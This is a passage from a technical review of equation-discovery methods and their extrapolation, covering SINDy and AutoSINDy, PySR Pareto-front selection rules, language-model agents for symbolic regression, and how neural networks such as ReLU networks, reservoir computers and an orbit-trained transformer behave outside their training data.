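Every sample comes from the same recording, however, so two terms that coincide throughout the recording also coincide in every sample. Without a penalty, the ensemble's coefficients for the pendulum would still vary by tens from sample to sample, so the user could see that something was wrong. With a penalty, nearly all the samples would give the same mixture of θ and sin θ, so a high inclusion probability would reflect the penalty and the user would have no warning.

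Fasel and colleagues also describe a version that draws random subsets of the library terms rather than of the data. This speeds up the search through large libraries, but they caution that a badly chosen cut-off can remove relevant terms.

AutoSINDy, the method that Basiri and Nicholson propose, removes overlapping terms before the final fit. It has three stages:

1. A symbolic-regression program called PySR searches for formulas on small random subsets of the data, and AutoSINDy splits these formulas into separate terms.
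2. AutoSINDy sorts the terms from simple to complex and keeps each one only if its correlation with every term already kept is below a set limit.
3. A version of SINDy that avoids differentiating noisy data selects the final terms and fits their coefficients.

Basiri and Nicholson tested AutoSINDy on six simulated systems at eight noise levels, with 960 runs per method. They counted a run as a recovery if the equation predicted the rates of change on a new trajectory with an R² above 0.99. AutoSINDy succeeded in 89.7% of runs. SINDy with a fixed library, its variant without differentiation, and PySR alone each succeeded in at most 45.0%.

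The same pruning can delete a true term. One test system obeys θ″ = −bω cos θ − kθ, whose first term is friction that depends on the angle. On small swings cos θ is close to 1, so ω cos θ is almost proportional to ω, and AutoSINDy keeps the simpler ω. This happened in 118 of the 160 runs on this system, and 117 of those 118 wrong equations still counted as recoveries. The new trajectory evidently stayed where the two terms are nearly proportional. Beyond 90°, cos θ is negative, so the true term adds energy while its replacement still removes it.

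Basiri and Nicholson report this failure and say that separating the terms would take data with larger swings. The same failure would occur with the student's pendulum. For angles between −0.5 and 0.5, the correlation between θ and sin θ is 0.9999, so AutoSINDy would keep θ and discard the sine unless the correlation limit is even higher.

Delahunt and Kutz treat overlap partly as a scoring problem. They use the overlaps in the data to rewrite a discovered equation into the equivalent form closest to the true equation, and they score that form. This is fair for measuring how well a method used its data, but it requires a benchmark whose true equation is known. The forms are also equivalent only where there are data. Rewriting the cubic as a sine would improve its score without changing what the cubic predicts at θ = 3.

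Another proposal is to replace the powers of each variable with orthogonal polynomials, such as Legendre's, which are uncorrelated when the data follow a particular distribution. Feng and colleagues found that this did not reliably help, and in some cases made the overlap worse, because real trajectories rarely follow that distribution. A change of basis also leaves the set of available functions unchanged, so two polynomials that agree on the data still agree when rewritten in Legendre form.

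### Remedies that add information

Larger swings make the sine much easier to distinguish from competing terms. The table shows the calculation repeated for 1,000 measurements with noise of 0.01 and a library of θ, θ³ and sin θ.

| Range of angles (radians) | Variance inflation factor of sin θ | Standard error of its coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | about 800 million | 32 |
| −1 to 1 | about 2.9 million | 1.0 |
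| −2 to 2 | about 7,800 | 0.04 |

With angles up to 2 radians, SINDy with λ = 0.5 would return the sine alone almost every time. The variance inflation factor is still very high by the usual standards, but the gap between the functions is now large enough to measure. Feng and colleagues likewise warn that no condition number guarantees success or failure.

Transients help for the same reason that off-surface motion helped with the cylinder wake. Basiri and Nicholson trained five methods on different parts of one recording of the Duffing oscillator. Without the first large swing, no method reached a median R² above 0.84 on a new trajectory. With it, AutoSINDy scored between 0.97 and 1.00, while the other methods, except a variant of AutoSINDy, stayed below 0.95. The swing was therefore necessary for a high score, but some methods could not use the information it added.

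Feng and colleagues simulated many short trajectories from starting points spread evenly through the state space. SINDy with orthogonal polynomials then recovered every equation of both the predator–prey system and the chemical network, where it had previously failed. They emphasize that the data now matched the distribution the polynomials require. But the new starting points also broke relations that had held along the original trajectories, such as the fixed total of x₂ + x₃, and this alone would make some equations identifiable. Either explanation is a reason to vary the starting conditions in an experiment. Li and colleagues also list a narrow range of starting conditions among the causes of wrong equations.

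Experimenters can use an ensemble to choose their next experiment. In the active-learning method of Fasel and colleagues, the ensemble makes predictions from 200 possible starting points. The experimenter measures the system at the point where the predictions differ most, adds the result to the data and repeats the process. On the Lorenz system, this method found the right terms more often than an ensemble using data from random starting points.

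For the pendulum, the true equation and the mixture with coefficients 31, −32 and 5.3 are indistinguishable below 0.5 radians but differ by about 7 at θ = 2. If an ensemble contained such mixtures, its models would disagree at large angles, which would give the student a reason to test there. But the method can only compare equations that the library allows. If every model in the ensemble is an ideal spring with nearly the same stiffness, the models will agree closely at θ = 2 even though they are all wrong.

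Knowledge of the pendulum can also rule out equations without a new measurement. The force on a rigid pendulum repeats every 2π because a full turn returns it to the same position. This excludes the linear and cubic equations, along with mixtures such as the one in the notebook.

Requiring the function to be periodic does not rule out every alternative to sin θ. The function 0.8 sin 2θ − 0.2 sin 3θ also repeats every 2π, and it stays within 0.006 of sin θ for angles between −0.5 and 0.5. At θ = 2 it equals −0.55, while sin θ equals 0.91, so it would give a force in the wrong direction. To rule it out, the student needs data from larger swings or another fact from mechanics. Gravity's turning effect is proportional to the weight's horizontal distance from the pivot, which for a rigid pendulum is proportional to sin θ.

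## Formula search without a fixed library

SINDy can only combine the terms on its list. Other programs assemble formulas from basic operations, so the student doesn't have to guess beforehand that the answer contains sin θ or θ³. These programs also produce more rival formulas, because they can build ones that nobody would have thought to list.

### How a program evolves formulas

PySR, which AutoSINDY uses to propose terms, works by genetic programming:

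1. The user chooses the permitted operations, for example +, −, ×, ÷, sin and exp. The program combines them with the input variables and constants into a population of small random formulas.
2. It calculates each formula's loss, usually the mean squared error on the training data.
3. It copies the better formulas with random changes. A mutation replaces, adds or removes part of a formula, and a crossover exchanges parts of two formulas.
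4. It adjusts the constants, discards worse formulas and repeats the process for many rounds.

Formulas tend to grow during the search. Morales and Sheppard (2025) note in *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* that redundancy makes this worse, since many candidates are written differently but are nearly the same function on the studied inputs. Some of this redundancy is harmless, as with sin(x + π/2) and cos x, which are equal everywhere. But sin x and its cubic approximation agree only near zero.

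The user can't know how long the right formula is, so PySR returns a Pareto front, a list of the best formulas it found at different levels of complexity, without any that a simpler formula matches or beats. Complexity is usually the number of operations, variables and constants. By that count, sin x has a complexity of 2, and x × (1 − 0.16 × x × x) has a complexity of 9.

Each formula on the front must have a lower loss than all the simpler ones, however small the improvement. Once the formulas fit to within the noise, further improvements come mostly from fitting the noise itself. The complex end of the front therefore consists largely of rival formulas that fit the data almost equally well. The true formula may be among them, or a rival of equal complexity with a slightly lower loss may have replaced it.

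PySR recommends one formula from the front with the help of a score, which Dong, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Machine Smarter than the Theorist*, give as

score = −(change in ln loss)/(change in complexity),

where both changes are relative to the next simpler formula on the front. Halving the loss at the cost of two extra symbols scores 0.35. Nothing in this calculation depends on how a formula behaves outside the training range.

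### A quadratic and its sine rival

Fall and Gaba, in *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression*, ran PySR on fifty measurements of

y = −1.793 + 0.125x + 0.163x²

at inputs between −2 and 2, with noise of 0.05. They then tested the formulas between 3 and 5. Three of the formulas on the front were:

| Complexity | Formula | Loss | R² from −2 to 2 | R² from 3 to 5 |
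|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.579 | 0.0557 | 0.00 | −12.6 |
| 6 | exp(x − 2.146) − 1.808 | 0.0102 | 0.82 | −43.1 |
| 10 | sin(0.167x + 0.608) × (x − 3.148) | 0.0014 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

PySR recommended the exponential. At x = 5 it gives 15.5, where the true value is 2.9 and the sine formula gives 1.8.

In this case the true formula is a quadratic and the rival contains a sine. Between x = −2 and x = 2 the sine formula stays within about 0.04 of the quadratic, with a typical gap near 0.01, so fifty measurements with noise of 0.05 can't reliably separate them. The sine formula scores better from x = 3 to x = 5, but it is still wrong. It falls back to zero near x = 15, where the quadratic has reached about 38.

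No polynomial remained on the front. The true formula, written as −1.793 + x × (0.125 + 0.163 × x), has a complexity of 9, one less than the sine formula. The preference for short formulas therefore doesn't explain why the true formula is missing. Probably the search never found it, or a simpler formula fitted these fifty points just as well.

The exponential's loss is seven times that of the sine formula and four times the noise variance, so a student who knew the noise level could reject it without new data. Fall and Gaba count two formulas as nearly tied if their losses differ by less than a chosen amount, here about 0.01. That is a large tolerance for outputs whose variance is only about 0.06.

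The recommendation also depends on the neighbouring formulas on the front. If the front had contained only the three formulas in the table, the sine formula would have scored 0.50 and the exponential 0.34. Other formulas on the front, or another rule in PySR, must have determined the choice.

### How often good and bad formulas share a front

Fall and Gaba measured how often a formula that fits the training range but fails beyond it appears on the same Pareto front as one that extrapolates well. They wrote a benchmark of twenty formulas in one variable, including polynomials, ratios, logarithms, and sines added to polynomials. They ran PySR five times on each, with fifty noisy points per run, and tested the results on an interval of the same width just to the right of the training range. They did the same with twenty formulas in the style of SRBench, a standard benchmark, half from physics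 and half from non-linear dynamics.

| The front contains a formula with R² above 0.5 outside the range and another with R² | Own benchmark | SRBench |
|---|---|---|
| below −10 | 22 of 100 runs | 49 of 100 runs |
| below 0 | 57 of 100 runs | 80 of 100 runs |

These counts overstate how often rivals occur, because they don't require the two formulas to have similar losses. On the quadratic's front, the constant scores −12.6 outside the range, so a front can meet the stricter criterion just by containing a constant and one good formula. The counts do show that the choice of formula from the front matters a great deal. In 24 of the 57 runs in the second row, PySR recommended the formula that extrapolated badly.

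### Choosing by slope and curvature at the edge

Most rules for choosing from a front look only at a formula's loss and its form. Fall and Gaba's rule also uses the shape of the data at the two ends of the training range:

1. At each end, fit a quadratic to the ten nearest measurements and take its slope and curvature at the end point.
2. Repeat the fit on 200 random resamples of those measurements to estimate how uncertain the slope and curvature are.
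3. For each formula on the front, calculate its own slope and curvature at both ends. Divide each difference from the data by its uncertainty, square the four results and add them up.
4. Discard formulas whose total exceeds 9.49, which under ideal conditions a correct formula would do 5% of the time. Among the rest, discard any that another formula beats on both this total and the loss, and choose the simplest that remains.

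If no formula passes, or if the chosen one has more than ten times the loss of PySR's recommendation, the rule keeps PySR's choice.

For the quadratic, the data near x = 2 give a slope of 0.56 ± 0.59 and a curvature of −0.14 ± 1.22. The sine formula has a slope of 0.70 and a curvature of 0.22 at this end, and the exponential's slope and curvature are both 0.86. Fall and Gaba describe the exponential's curvature as inconsistent with the data, but by their own figures it is less than one standard deviation from the estimate. The slope and curvature at this end favour the sine formula only slightly.

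On their own benchmark, the rule more than doubled the share of runs with acceptable extrapolation. They also tested a version of minimum description length on the same fronts, as well as a weighted sum of it and the rule.

| Rule for choosing from the front | Runs with R² above 0.5 | Median R² |
|---|---|---|
| PySR's recommendation | 14% | −2.07 |
| Slope and curvature at the edges | 34% | −0.53 |
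| Description length | 35% | −0.72 |
| Edges and description length together | 39% | −0.17 |

The edge rule did better than PySR on 15 of the 20 formulas (p = 0.04) and better than description length on 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A different penalty on length therefore achieves about as much, so most of the gain over PySR doesn't need information from the edges. Even the best rule had a negative median score, meaning that in a typical run the chosen formula predicted worse than the average of the test values would have.

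The gain disappeared on SRBench, where PySR's recommendation and the edge rule each extrapolated acceptably in 60% of runs. The edge rule was better on 7 formulas, worse on 10 and tied on 3. It raised the average R² from −7.16 to 0.90 on the resonance curve 1/(1 + (x − 2)²), but lowered the average from 1.00 to 0.34 on a formula for a pendulum. Fall and Gaba's explanation is that good and bad formulas on these fronts often have similar slopes and curvatures at the edges. The rule also did no better than PySR with two or three input variables.

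A rule that uses the edges of the training range would not help the student, because the edges are still inside that range and the rule can only use differences that the training data already contain. At x = 1, the sine and its Taylor cubic differ by 0.04 in slope and 0.16 in curvature. With fifty evenly spaced measurements and noise of 0.1, the uncertainties in slope and curvature would be about 1 and 5, too large to detect these differences.

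### Two extrapolation tests in practice

The 2022 symbolic-regression competition at GECCO, a conference on evolutionary computation, included an extrapolation track. Thirteen programs were trained on inputs from −15 to 15 and tested on inputs from 15 to 40. Fall and Gaba report that most had a negative R² on the test. The organisers suggested that offering several formulas with similar training accuracy could help users judge which one is likely to extrapolate.

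The function was erf(0.22x) + 0.17 sin(5.5x). The first term is an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1 by x = 15, and the second adds a small ripple. Beyond 15, only the ripple varies, so predicting 1 everywhere would score about zero. Fall and Gaba ran the task five times with PySR and got scores between −174 and −177. These scores correspond to a typical error of about 1.6, so the formulas missed both the plateau and the ripple.

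None of the four selection rules they tried did well on these fronts. Their edge rule could not detect the ripple because the stretch of data it used at each end was four ripples wide. No selection rule can recover a formula that isn't on the front, and Fall and Gaba agree with the organisers that the failure lies at least partly in the search.

Dong and colleagues report a more successful case from particle physics. When an electron and a positron collide and produce invisible particles, they may also emit a photon. To a good approximation, the distribution of photons follows

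(1 + (1 − x)²)/(x sin²θ),

where x is the photon's energy as a fraction of the beam energy and θ is its angle to the beam. Given exact values of this function, PySR found it, and the loss dropped from 8.6 to almost zero at the right complexity. Dong and colleagues then simulated 100 million photons and gave PySR the counts in a grid of 10,000 cells. Random variation in the counts now kept the loss from reaching zero.

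| Complexity | Formula, multiplied by sin²θ | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −0.039 + 0.063/x | 0.00832 | 1.59 |
| 11 | −0.030 + 0.063/(x − 0.012) | 0.00272 | 0.56 |
| 13 | −0.068 + 0.068/x + 0.034x | 0.000153 | 1.44 |
| 15 | −0.067 + 0.067/x + 0.034x − 0.001 sin θ | 0.000151 | 0.007 |

The formula with complexity 13 is correct, apart from an overall factor and rounding. It has a lower score than the formula with complexity 9, so selecting by score alone would have given the wrong formula. The formula with complexity 15 adds a small spurious term and has a slightly lower loss.

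Dong and colleagues repeated the search with data from a smaller rectangle of energies and angles, then compared the resulting formulas with the true function outside it. All four formulas fitted reasonably well inside the rectangle. Only those with complexities 13 and 15 were accurate outside it, and the correct one was the more accurate of the two. The extrapolation test separated two formulas that had nearly tied on loss, which was possible because Dong and colleagues knew the true function.

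They had no such formula for a fuller simulation, in which each invisible particle has a mass of 225 GeV and the collision energy is 500 GeV. PySR returned −11.72 + (2.42 − 0.057/x)/x, followed by more complex versions that add x, 2x or 3x and adjust the constants to compensate. The losses range from 0.115 to 0.111. Dong and colleagues suggest that extrapolation might count against the more complex versions, but there is little room to extrapolate because conservation of energy and momentum limits x to 0.19 at these masses, and the training data already reach that limit.

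### Networks made of mathematical operations

Martius and Lampert took another approach in 2016 with the Equation Learner, a neural network whose units apply operations such as sine and multiplication to weighted sums of their inputs, instead of the usual activation function. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. A penalty pushes small weights towards zero, and the program then removes those connections, leaving an explicit formula.

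A network with sine and multiplication units and enough layers can represent both sin x and x − x³/6. The two have nearly the same loss on the student's data, so the starting weights and the penalty determine which one training produces.

The original network left out division, which many physical laws need. Later versions allowed it only if the denominator never changed sign. Garmaev, Gauché and Fink explain the difficulty in *Complex Equation Learner* with a model 1/(x + a) that has to learn the function 1/x, so the right answer is a = 0. Each measurement at x contributes to the gradient in proportion to

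a/(x(x + a)³).

If a is positive, this is negative for x between −a and 0 and positive elsewhere. The contributions partly cancel, and the gradient does not consistently point towards zero.

Garmaev and colleagues solve this problem by letting the weights be complex numbers during training. With a = 0.1i, for example, the real part of the model is x/(x² + 0.01), which is finite at every real x. Training can then move the weights around values that would make the model infinite, while a small penalty pushes them back towards real values. Complex weights also let the network use logarithms and square roots without restricting their inputs. The researchers report that the method recovers the resonance peaks in measured vibration data, where a formula without division would have to approximate each peak.

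A similar cancellation occurs when a model sin(bx) has to learn the frequency of a sine. Complex weights offer no obvious way around it here, because the network passes only the real part of its input to the sine. The frequency matters for extrapolation because an error in it causes a phase error that grows with |x|.

Garmaev and colleagues judge formulas mainly by their error outside the training range, and treat low error there as a practical proxy for having found the true formula. They prefer this to comparing formulas symbolically, because algebra software often fails to recognise that two formulas are equivalent.

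### Language models as searchers

A language model can propose formulas using scientific knowledge from its training text. This knowledge can help distinguish between formulas that fit the data equally well. For example, a pendulum's force repeats every turn, which rules out formulas that don't repeat. But using this knowledge also makes success hard to interpret. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-SRBench* that many benchmarks use well-known equations, which a model may have memorised.

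In earlier systems, the model only suggested formulas to a conventional search. *SR-Scientist* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2026) turned the model into an agent that writes code to analyse the data, tests an equation and revises it based on the result. In *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026), agents can instead steer PySR by choosing its variables, operations, structural limits and starting formulas, without changing its search algorithm. These choices determine which rival formulas PySR can build.

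*清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), an October article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced), describes two projects from Tsinghua University. The first, SRHarness, is software that supports agents that search for formulas. It gives them standard tools for fitting and scoring formulas, keeps a lasting record of candidates as a Pareto front, and manages restarts. The table shows how often agents found the right formula in a set of disguised physics equations. The last column gives results for the same problems without variable names or scientific context.

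| System | Language model | With context | Without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRHarness | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 93.7% | 73.0% |
| SR-Scientist | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 62.2% | 39.6% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | DeepSeek-v4-flash | – | 20.7% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | – | 68.5% |

SRHarness improves the search a great deal with the same language model. But removing the context lowers its performance by about 21 percentage points, so part of its success comes from knowledge of the subject, whether understanding or recall. In a separate experiment, showing the agent only its best formula so far, instead of the full record of candidates, lowered recovery from 74.5% to 66.7%. A front evidently helps an agent during the search as well as a person afterwards.

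On another set of problems, made up of invented equations from four sciences, SRHarness with a newer model reached 95.5% accuracy inside the training distribution and 92.4% outside it. That small gap is a good result for extrapolation, at least on equations of this kind.

Accurate predictions and the right form don't always go together. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) scores the two separately. GPT-5.5's formula for the Keeling curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, predicted better than the reference but captured only the trend of the hidden law. Its formula for how glass bends different colours of light recovered the whole law but predicted worse than the reference. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) classifies formulas that pass the prediction test but miss the law as "predictive alternatives".

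### Finding a formula and explaining it

Yu, Zhang, Cheng, Ding and Li published MechBench, the second Tsinghua project, in September 2026. In it, an agent has to find both the law that relates the observed quantities and the mechanism that produces the law. For the planets, the law is Kepler's and the mechanism is Newton's gravity.

Yu and colleagues started from 16 families of known mechanisms in physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, and altered them so that an agent couldn't answer by recalling a textbook. This gave 512 problems, of which 80 form a core set for closer study. To check a mechanism, they use it to calculate an internal quantity that the law doesn't determine, such as a planet's acceleration towards the sun. They also looked for other plausible mechanisms that would produce the same observations, and removed any problem where they found one. Exact observational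 equivalence should therefore explain few of the failures.

机器之心 gives these results for Codex on the core set:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Found the law | 35.0% | 72.5% |
| Found the mechanism | 13.8% | 47.5% |
| Missed the mechanism after finding the law | 64.3% | 43.1% |

The newer model more than doubled the first figure and more than tripled the second, so models are quickly getting better at finding mechanisms. The newer model still missed the mechanism in 25 of the 58 problems where it had found the law. The percentages imply that it also found five mechanisms without finding the corresponding law, so the second task doesn't always depend on the first.

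When the researchers gave an agent the correct law at the start, it found the mechanism in 45% of the core problems, compared with 13.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in finding the law, but the agent still missed more than half of the mechanisms. Problems with more alterations were harder, and on those with five, GPT-6 Astra found half of the laws and an eighth of the mechanisms.

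*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a related benchmark. It takes mechanisms from published papers, turns them into equations and uses these to generate outcomes for the conditions recorded in real data sets. An agent studies some of the outcomes and writes an explanation in words. A separate language model then reads only the explanation and predicts, for data the agent hasn't seen, whether the outcome rises, falls or stays the same when one condition changes.

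| Explanation given to the second model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 16.8% |
| One for a different mechanism | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| Best agent's (Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol) | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| Correct, in words only | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Correct, with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |

A task is hard if looking at each condition separately gives the wrong direction for at least six of ten comparisons. On these tasks, the best agent's explanation scored only 11 points higher than an explanation of something else.

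One possible reason is that the data allow too many explanations. The position paper *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* argues that this is normal in data with many variables, and that language models tend to hide it by collapsing the many explanations that fit. A simpler cause, which Xie and colleagues found in two agents, is overlooking evidence in the data they already have. On 40 of the tasks, the researchers gave both agents summaries, calculated from that data, of how the outcome varied with the conditions, and accuracy rose by 10 points for each.

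## Neural networks tested outside their training data

A neural network that has learned the sine function from data between −1 and 1 still gives a value at x = 6, but the data don't determine that value. It depends on how the network's units are arranged, the activation function (the fixed curve that each unit applies to its input) and the training procedure. For many networks, one can work out the general shape of the predictions far from the data before running the network.

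### Straight lines, plateaus and waves

The ReLU, a widely used activation function, replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each unit computes max(0, wx + b), which is zero on one side of a kink at x = −b/w and a sloping line on the other. The network adds up multiples of these bent lines, so its graph consists of straight pieces and is a single straight line past the last kink. Extra layers add more pieces, but the number stays finite, so the graph still ends in a straight line.

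If the student's network matches the height and slope of the sine at x = 1 and has no kinks further out, it follows the tangent to 3.5 at x = 6, where the sine is −0.28. If a unit has a kink further out, say at x = 3, the training data can't determine where that kink should be, because the unit outputs either zero or a straight line throughout the training range. If it outputs zero, it has no effect on the fit, and gradient descent leaves its weights at their random starting values. If it outputs a line, the data constrain only the sum of this line and the other units' outputs. Two networks with different starting weights can therefore agree between −1 and 1 but disagree at x = 6.

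*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extended this to networks with many inputs. It showed that ReLU networks trained by gradient descent quickly become linear as inputs move away from the origin in any direction, so they can't extrapolate most non-linear functions.

Other standard activation functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid, level off for large inputs, so a network made of them approaches a constant, much like the flattened sine. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved that networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid units all fail to extrapolate simple periodic functions. They proposed the activation function u(z) = z + sin²z, which never slopes downward, and they report that it keeps a property that makes ReLU networks easy to train.

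With this activation, two units are enough to produce the student's sine:

u(x/2 + π/4) − u(x/2 − π/4) = sin x + π/2.

Subtracting the constant π/2 gives the sine at every x. But if the data came from a cubic, this network would fail beyond the training range, because its output grows at most linearly with x. The choice of activation function, like the choice of SINDy's library, therefore limits which functions the model can extrapolate.

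The student could also keep the ReLU and give the network sin x as its input instead of x. The prediction at x = 6 would then be right, but only because the student already suspected a sine, as with a SINDy library that contains only sin θ.

Both results from 2020 still hold, since they follow largely from the shapes of the activation functions. More recent work covers moving systems and planetary orbits, and changes the networks' built-in assumptions or their training data.

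### Systems with several attractors

A particle that moves with friction between two valleys might obey x″ = x − x³ − 0.5x′. Almost every motion ends at rest at x = 1 or x = −1. The starting positions and velocities that lead to one of these resting points form its basin of attraction. Trajectories never cross from one basin to the other, so recordings that end at x = 1 contain no states from the other basin, however long they are.

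Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, ask when a model trained in some basins also works in the rest. They don't use the mean squared error, because in a chaotic system tiny errors in the starting state make even a perfect model drift away from the recorded trajectory. They define two other errors:

- The statistical error compares how much time the true and modelled trajectories spend in each part of the state space, and adds up the differences over many starting points.
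- The topological error is the share of starting points from which the model shows the wrong long-run behaviour. To pass, it must settle close to the true attractor, and nearby trajectories must separate or converge at about the right rate.

If a model misses one attractor, both errors are proportional to the size of that attractor's basin.

Göring and colleagues call a problem strictly learnable if every model in a class that has zero error in the training basins also has zero error in the others. For library methods such as SINDy, they prove that one trajectory is enough if the library contains the right terms, unless some combination of the library's terms cancels along that trajectory, as can happen on the unit circle. In one example with two cycles, SINDy recovered the whole system from data that included the inner cycle, but not from the outer cycle, where such a cancellation occurs.

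The result differs for the class of all vector fields with continuous derivatives, which flexible networks can approximate. Under a mild condition on the unseen region, infinitely many of these fields have zero error in the training basins and substantial error elsewhere. In the two-valley example, one could reshape the valley around x = −1 without changing the vector field anywhere in the other basin.

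This theorem shows that wrong models exist, but training might still avoid them. Göring and colleagues therefore trained three common kinds of black-box model, 50 times each, on four trajectories from one basin of a Duffing oscillator, which has two resting points. The models matched the training data but failed to reproduce the other resting point. More data from the same basin didn't help, but data from both basins quickly did. SINDy generalised to the second basin when its library contained the cubic term. Without that term, its equation was at best locally correct.

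The networks were flexible enough to represent both basins, so Göring and colleagues looked for the cause in training. They took 20 recurrent networks that already reproduced both basins and trained them further on data from only one. The error in that basin stayed about the same, while the error in the other rose about twentyfold. The original solution was a saddle point of the loss, meaning that the loss didn't increase in some directions around it. Removing the second basin's data added directions in which training could drift away from that solution.

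The starting weights also matter. With the usual small random weights, every untrained network in one test had a single resting point. Larger weights gave some networks several attractors, but made them almost impossible to train.

Building an assumption of symmetry into the network could solve the two-valley problem. The equation x″ = x − x³ − 0.5x′ stays the same if position and velocity both change sign, so a network with this symmetry would get the second valley right whenever it got the first right. If the real valleys had different depths, this network would get at least one of them wrong.

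### Reservoir computers and the exact force

A reservoir computer feeds data into a large, fixed random network and trains only the weights that turn the network's state into a prediction. This makes training fast, but the network needs a stretch of recorded data to warm up before it can predict from a new starting point.

Zhang and Cornelius (2022), in *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing*, tested reservoir computing on a pendulum with an iron bob that swings above three magnets and eventually comes to rest at one of them. They made the task easy by training each model on a single trajectory and then testing whether it could reproduce it. In their main example, the model succeeded only after a warm-up of about 6 time units, or 300 measurements. By then the bob had almost too little energy to escape from its magnet, so there was little left to predict. With a slightly shorter warm-up, the predicted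 motion swung wildly and didn't settle at any magnet. Doubling the network from 300 to 600 units made no difference.

Zhang and Cornelius then tried next-generation reservoir computing, which needs hardly any warm-up. It replaces the random network with a list of features g, calculated from the current state and sometimes a few earlier ones. The prediction is

x(t+1) = x(t) + W g(t),

where training determines only the weights W. This resembles SINDy without the deletion of small terms, and the choice of features matters just as much.

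A magnet at position (a, b) pulls the bob in the x direction with a force (a − x)/D³, where D = √((a − x)² + (b − y)² + h²) and h is the bob's height. When the model's features included the exact expressions for the magnets' pull, it reproduced the intricate basins accurately, even after training on a single trajectory. With a 1% uncertainty in those expressions, it did barely better than random guessing.

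However, predicting the final magnet is a very strict test because the basins are finely interwoven. *Learning Beyond Experience*, a paper on the same problem, points out that a small error at one step can push a trajectory into the wrong basin. A model can therefore score close to chance even if its force is nearly right almost everywhere.

*Learning Beyond Experience* (2025) also reports a more favourable result, in which reservoir computers generalise to parts of the state space that are missing from their training data. Its training scheme combines many separate trajectories, which cover more of the motion before the system settles. The result is compatible with the theorem of Göring and colleagues, because the existence of wrong models doesn't mean every training procedure returns one.

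*Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026) studies systems whose parameters change. At a tipping point, a small change in a parameter produces a different kind of long-run behaviour. Some earlier networks, trained on many related systems at once, developed internal features that followed the changing parameter, but they usually needed new data after a tipping point. Trede and colleagues traced this to three mismatches between the networks' structure and typical physical systems. Once they corrected these mismatches, the networks predicted behaviour beyond tipping points accurately without new data. The improvement came from assumptions that suited the system better, as it did with the periodic activation function.

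### A transformer trained on planetary orbits

Kepler described a planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton explained it by a force proportional to the product of the two bodies' masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For one planet and a much heavier star, both descriptions give the same orbit. A network could therefore predict orbits accurately by continuing ellipses, without calculating any forces. Its predictions would be wrong if, say, a second star passed by, because the planet would then leave its ellipse.

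Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's mechanics. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters to predict what comes next in a sequence. The training data were 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars, with each coordinate sorted into one of 7,000 bins. On new solar systems, the predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, the mean squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stood still.

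Their test, the *inductive bias probe*, relies on fine-tuning, which means training a network further on a small data set for a new task. A few examples leave many functions possible, so the network's predictions for other inputs show which of these functions its earlier training favours. The test has four steps:

1. Create a small data set whose outputs are a simple function of the Newtonian state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
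2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on this data set and record its predictions for new inputs.
3. Repeat this with 100 data sets of 100 examples each.
4. Check whether inputs with similar states consistently receive similar predictions, and compare the result with that of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.

The transformer did poorly. It often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

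Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the gravitational force, using about 10,000 simulated systems. They drew five samples of 1,000 predictions and ran PySR on each sample to find a formula in m₁, m₂ and r. The permitted operations were enough to build Newton's law.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45)/(1/r + m₂) |
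| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of these formulas don't contain the distance. When Vafa and colleagues applied the same procedure to the oracle's predictions, PySR returned Newton's law for all five samples, so the search could find that law.

A cautious conclusion from the table is that the network's force predictions follow no simple law. The table doesn't show that the network contains five laws of gravity, because all five samples come from the same fine-tuned network, and PySR can return very different formulas for slightly different data when no short formula fits well.

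Unfamiliar inputs don't explain the failure either. Vafa and colleagues tested the network on the states most similar to those in the fine-tuning data, which included two force values from every test orbit. The network failed to transfer what it had learned about positions to a new quantity, even within a familiar range. In a variant with two bodies of similar mass, PySR returned m₁/exp(r), which is also wrong.

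In a related experiment, networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello predicted legal next moves almost perfectly. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board, the networks often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the reconstructed board frequently matched those on the true one. Predicting a legal move doesn't require telling apart two boards with the same legal moves, so the training task does little to teach a network the difference.

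A Chinese newspaper article, 张 (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, probably describes the orbit experiment with the wrong year. 张 writes that in July 2026 Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Vafa's co-authors, and colleagues gave an orbital model several simulated planetary systems, and that it produced a different wrong law for each. The design and result match those in the July 2025 paper.

### Networks that do contain the force

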